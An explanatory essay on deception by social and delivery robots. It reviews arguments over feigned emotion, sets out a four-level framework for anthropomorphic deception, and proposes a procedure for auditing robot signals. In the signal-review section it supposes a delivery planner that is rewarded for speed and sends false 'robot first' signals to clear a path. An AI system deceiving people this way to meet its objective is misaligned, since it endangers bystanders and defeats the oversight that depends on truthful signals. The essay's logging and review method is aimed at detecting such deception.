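Some researchers think a robot can display feelings without deceiving anyone. In Rosero and colleagues' summary of this view, the displays are acceptable if they are consistent, fit the situation and come from a robot whose design gives people accurate expectations of its abilities. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic and performance. *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), a robotics workshop announcement, calls for deceptive behaviours that respect people's autonomy and well-being, especially those of patients, children and older people.

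Critics reply that a robot's display of feeling influences people even when the robot feels nothing. It can make them easier to manipulate, or gradually worse at responding to real social cues. Sharkey and Sharkey hold that deception by social robots is wrong when it harms individuals or society, whoever benefits from it. In the home goods story, Anita acted out of concern for a machine that felt no pain, and a colleague had to do extra work as a result.

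One useful test is whether the pretence would still work if people knew about it. A magic trick would, and the ice cream routine probably would too. But if Anita had known that the robot couldn't feel pain, she would have had no reason to stop it.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes four levels of pretence to replace the choice between allowing and banning it. The levels depend on whether a system claims to be humanlike, to act on its own goals, or to have a lasting self with feelings.

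| Level | What the system claims | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A delivery robot that doesn't speak | Service and rescue robots |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2 | Goals of its own, without a correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Learning or health, with a strong reason |
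| 3 | Feelings or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

In an earlier experiment, two cleaning robots tried to get people to move out of the way. One described itself as "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job", which the framework puts at Level 2. The other said that it would like to party with the person afterwards, which is Level 3 because it suggests a continuing relationship. Babel and colleagues consider Level 3 legally questionable in the European Union, where the AI Act bans harmful manipulation and requires AI systems to disclose what they are.

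The framework also calls for informed consent at every level, through a conversation about the system's aims, methods and risks instead of a clause in a user agreement. A delivery robot can't have that conversation with everyone it passes. Read strictly, the rule would cause trouble even for the Seoul robots that played "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." That message is harmless and true, but it would count as Level 2 because the framework treats speech as a humanlike claim and "I" as a claim to agency.

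The framework measures how human a robot claims to be, so it mainly covers feigned states. A silent robot at Level 0 could still signal left and turn right, or record everyone it passes. A company therefore needs to check separately whether each signal is true.

Whether a robot should feign feelings is probably easiest to decide for bystanders. An encounter of a few seconds is too short for the bonding that people offered as a justification, and the robot can make the same request by saying "Please move the chair, I can't get past" as it could by displaying distress.

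### A review procedure for signals

The first step is to list every signal the robot gives, including the ones nobody designed. A halt in a corridor belongs on the list because people take it as yielding, and so does the absence of a recording light. For each signal, the company should write down the meaning people report in tests, which may differ from the designer's, and the state that must be true whenever the signal appears. Part of the list for a hospital robot carrying linen might look like this.

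| Signal | What must be true | Evidence to log |
|---|---|---|
| Left indicator | The robot will turn left at the next junction | Its position until it has passed the junction |
| Green "go ahead" light | It will stay still until the person has passed | Wheel speed and the person's position |
| Halt without a light | It won't set off into someone's path | Where people are when it restarts |
| Head turned towards a person | Its sensors are tracking that person | The tracker's output at that moment |
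| Recording light off | No camera is storing images | Camera and storage activity |
| "I'm happy to help" | Nobody can say | None, so remove the phrase |

If the robot's software chooses signals by predicting how people will react, as the planner by Che and colleagues does, it should choose only from signals that are currently true. Otherwise, a planner rewarded for fast deliveries could send a false "robot first" signal to clear the pavement.

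The second step is to log each signal together with evidence of the robot's state from a different source. If the planner both switches on the green light and writes "giving way" in the log, the two will agree even when the robot doesn't give way. Wheel sensors provide an independent check. Many signals indicate what the robot will do in the next few seconds, so logging must continue until the robot has either done it or failed to. Suppose the green light comes on 2,000 times in a month and the robot moves off too early in ten of them. Its false-signal rate is then 1 in 200, and the company can investigate each case.

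An engineer should sort those ten cases into sensor faults, changes of plan and signals the robot gave because they mislead. Ward and colleagues' test for intention can help identify the last group. The engineer can replay the situation in simulation with a pedestrian who ignores the light. If the false signal disappears, the robot was probably using it to influence the pedestrian. If it remains, a fault or a badly chosen rule is more likely.

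Finally, someone has to decide when to allow exceptions. In 2018, the roboticist Ronald Arkin wrote in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* that researchers had no guidelines on robot deception. The framework by Babel and colleagues requires consent and a justification but doesn't specify who should judge them. The team whose delivery times would improve through the deception shouldn't be the judge. A safety or ethics reviewer with the power to refuse is a better choice, together with someone who represents the people the robot will mislead. The approval should specify the signal, place, reason and end date, and the company that deploys the robot should answer for it.

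Some signals should always be truthful, including any that tell people whether the robot will stop, which way it will go, whether it has detected them or whether it is recording them. Bystanders can't agree to a deception in advance, and a false signal about stopping can lead to an injury before anyone can explain. An ice cream robot could still be allowed to trick customers if a sign at the stall explains the trick and customers can ask for a plain handover.
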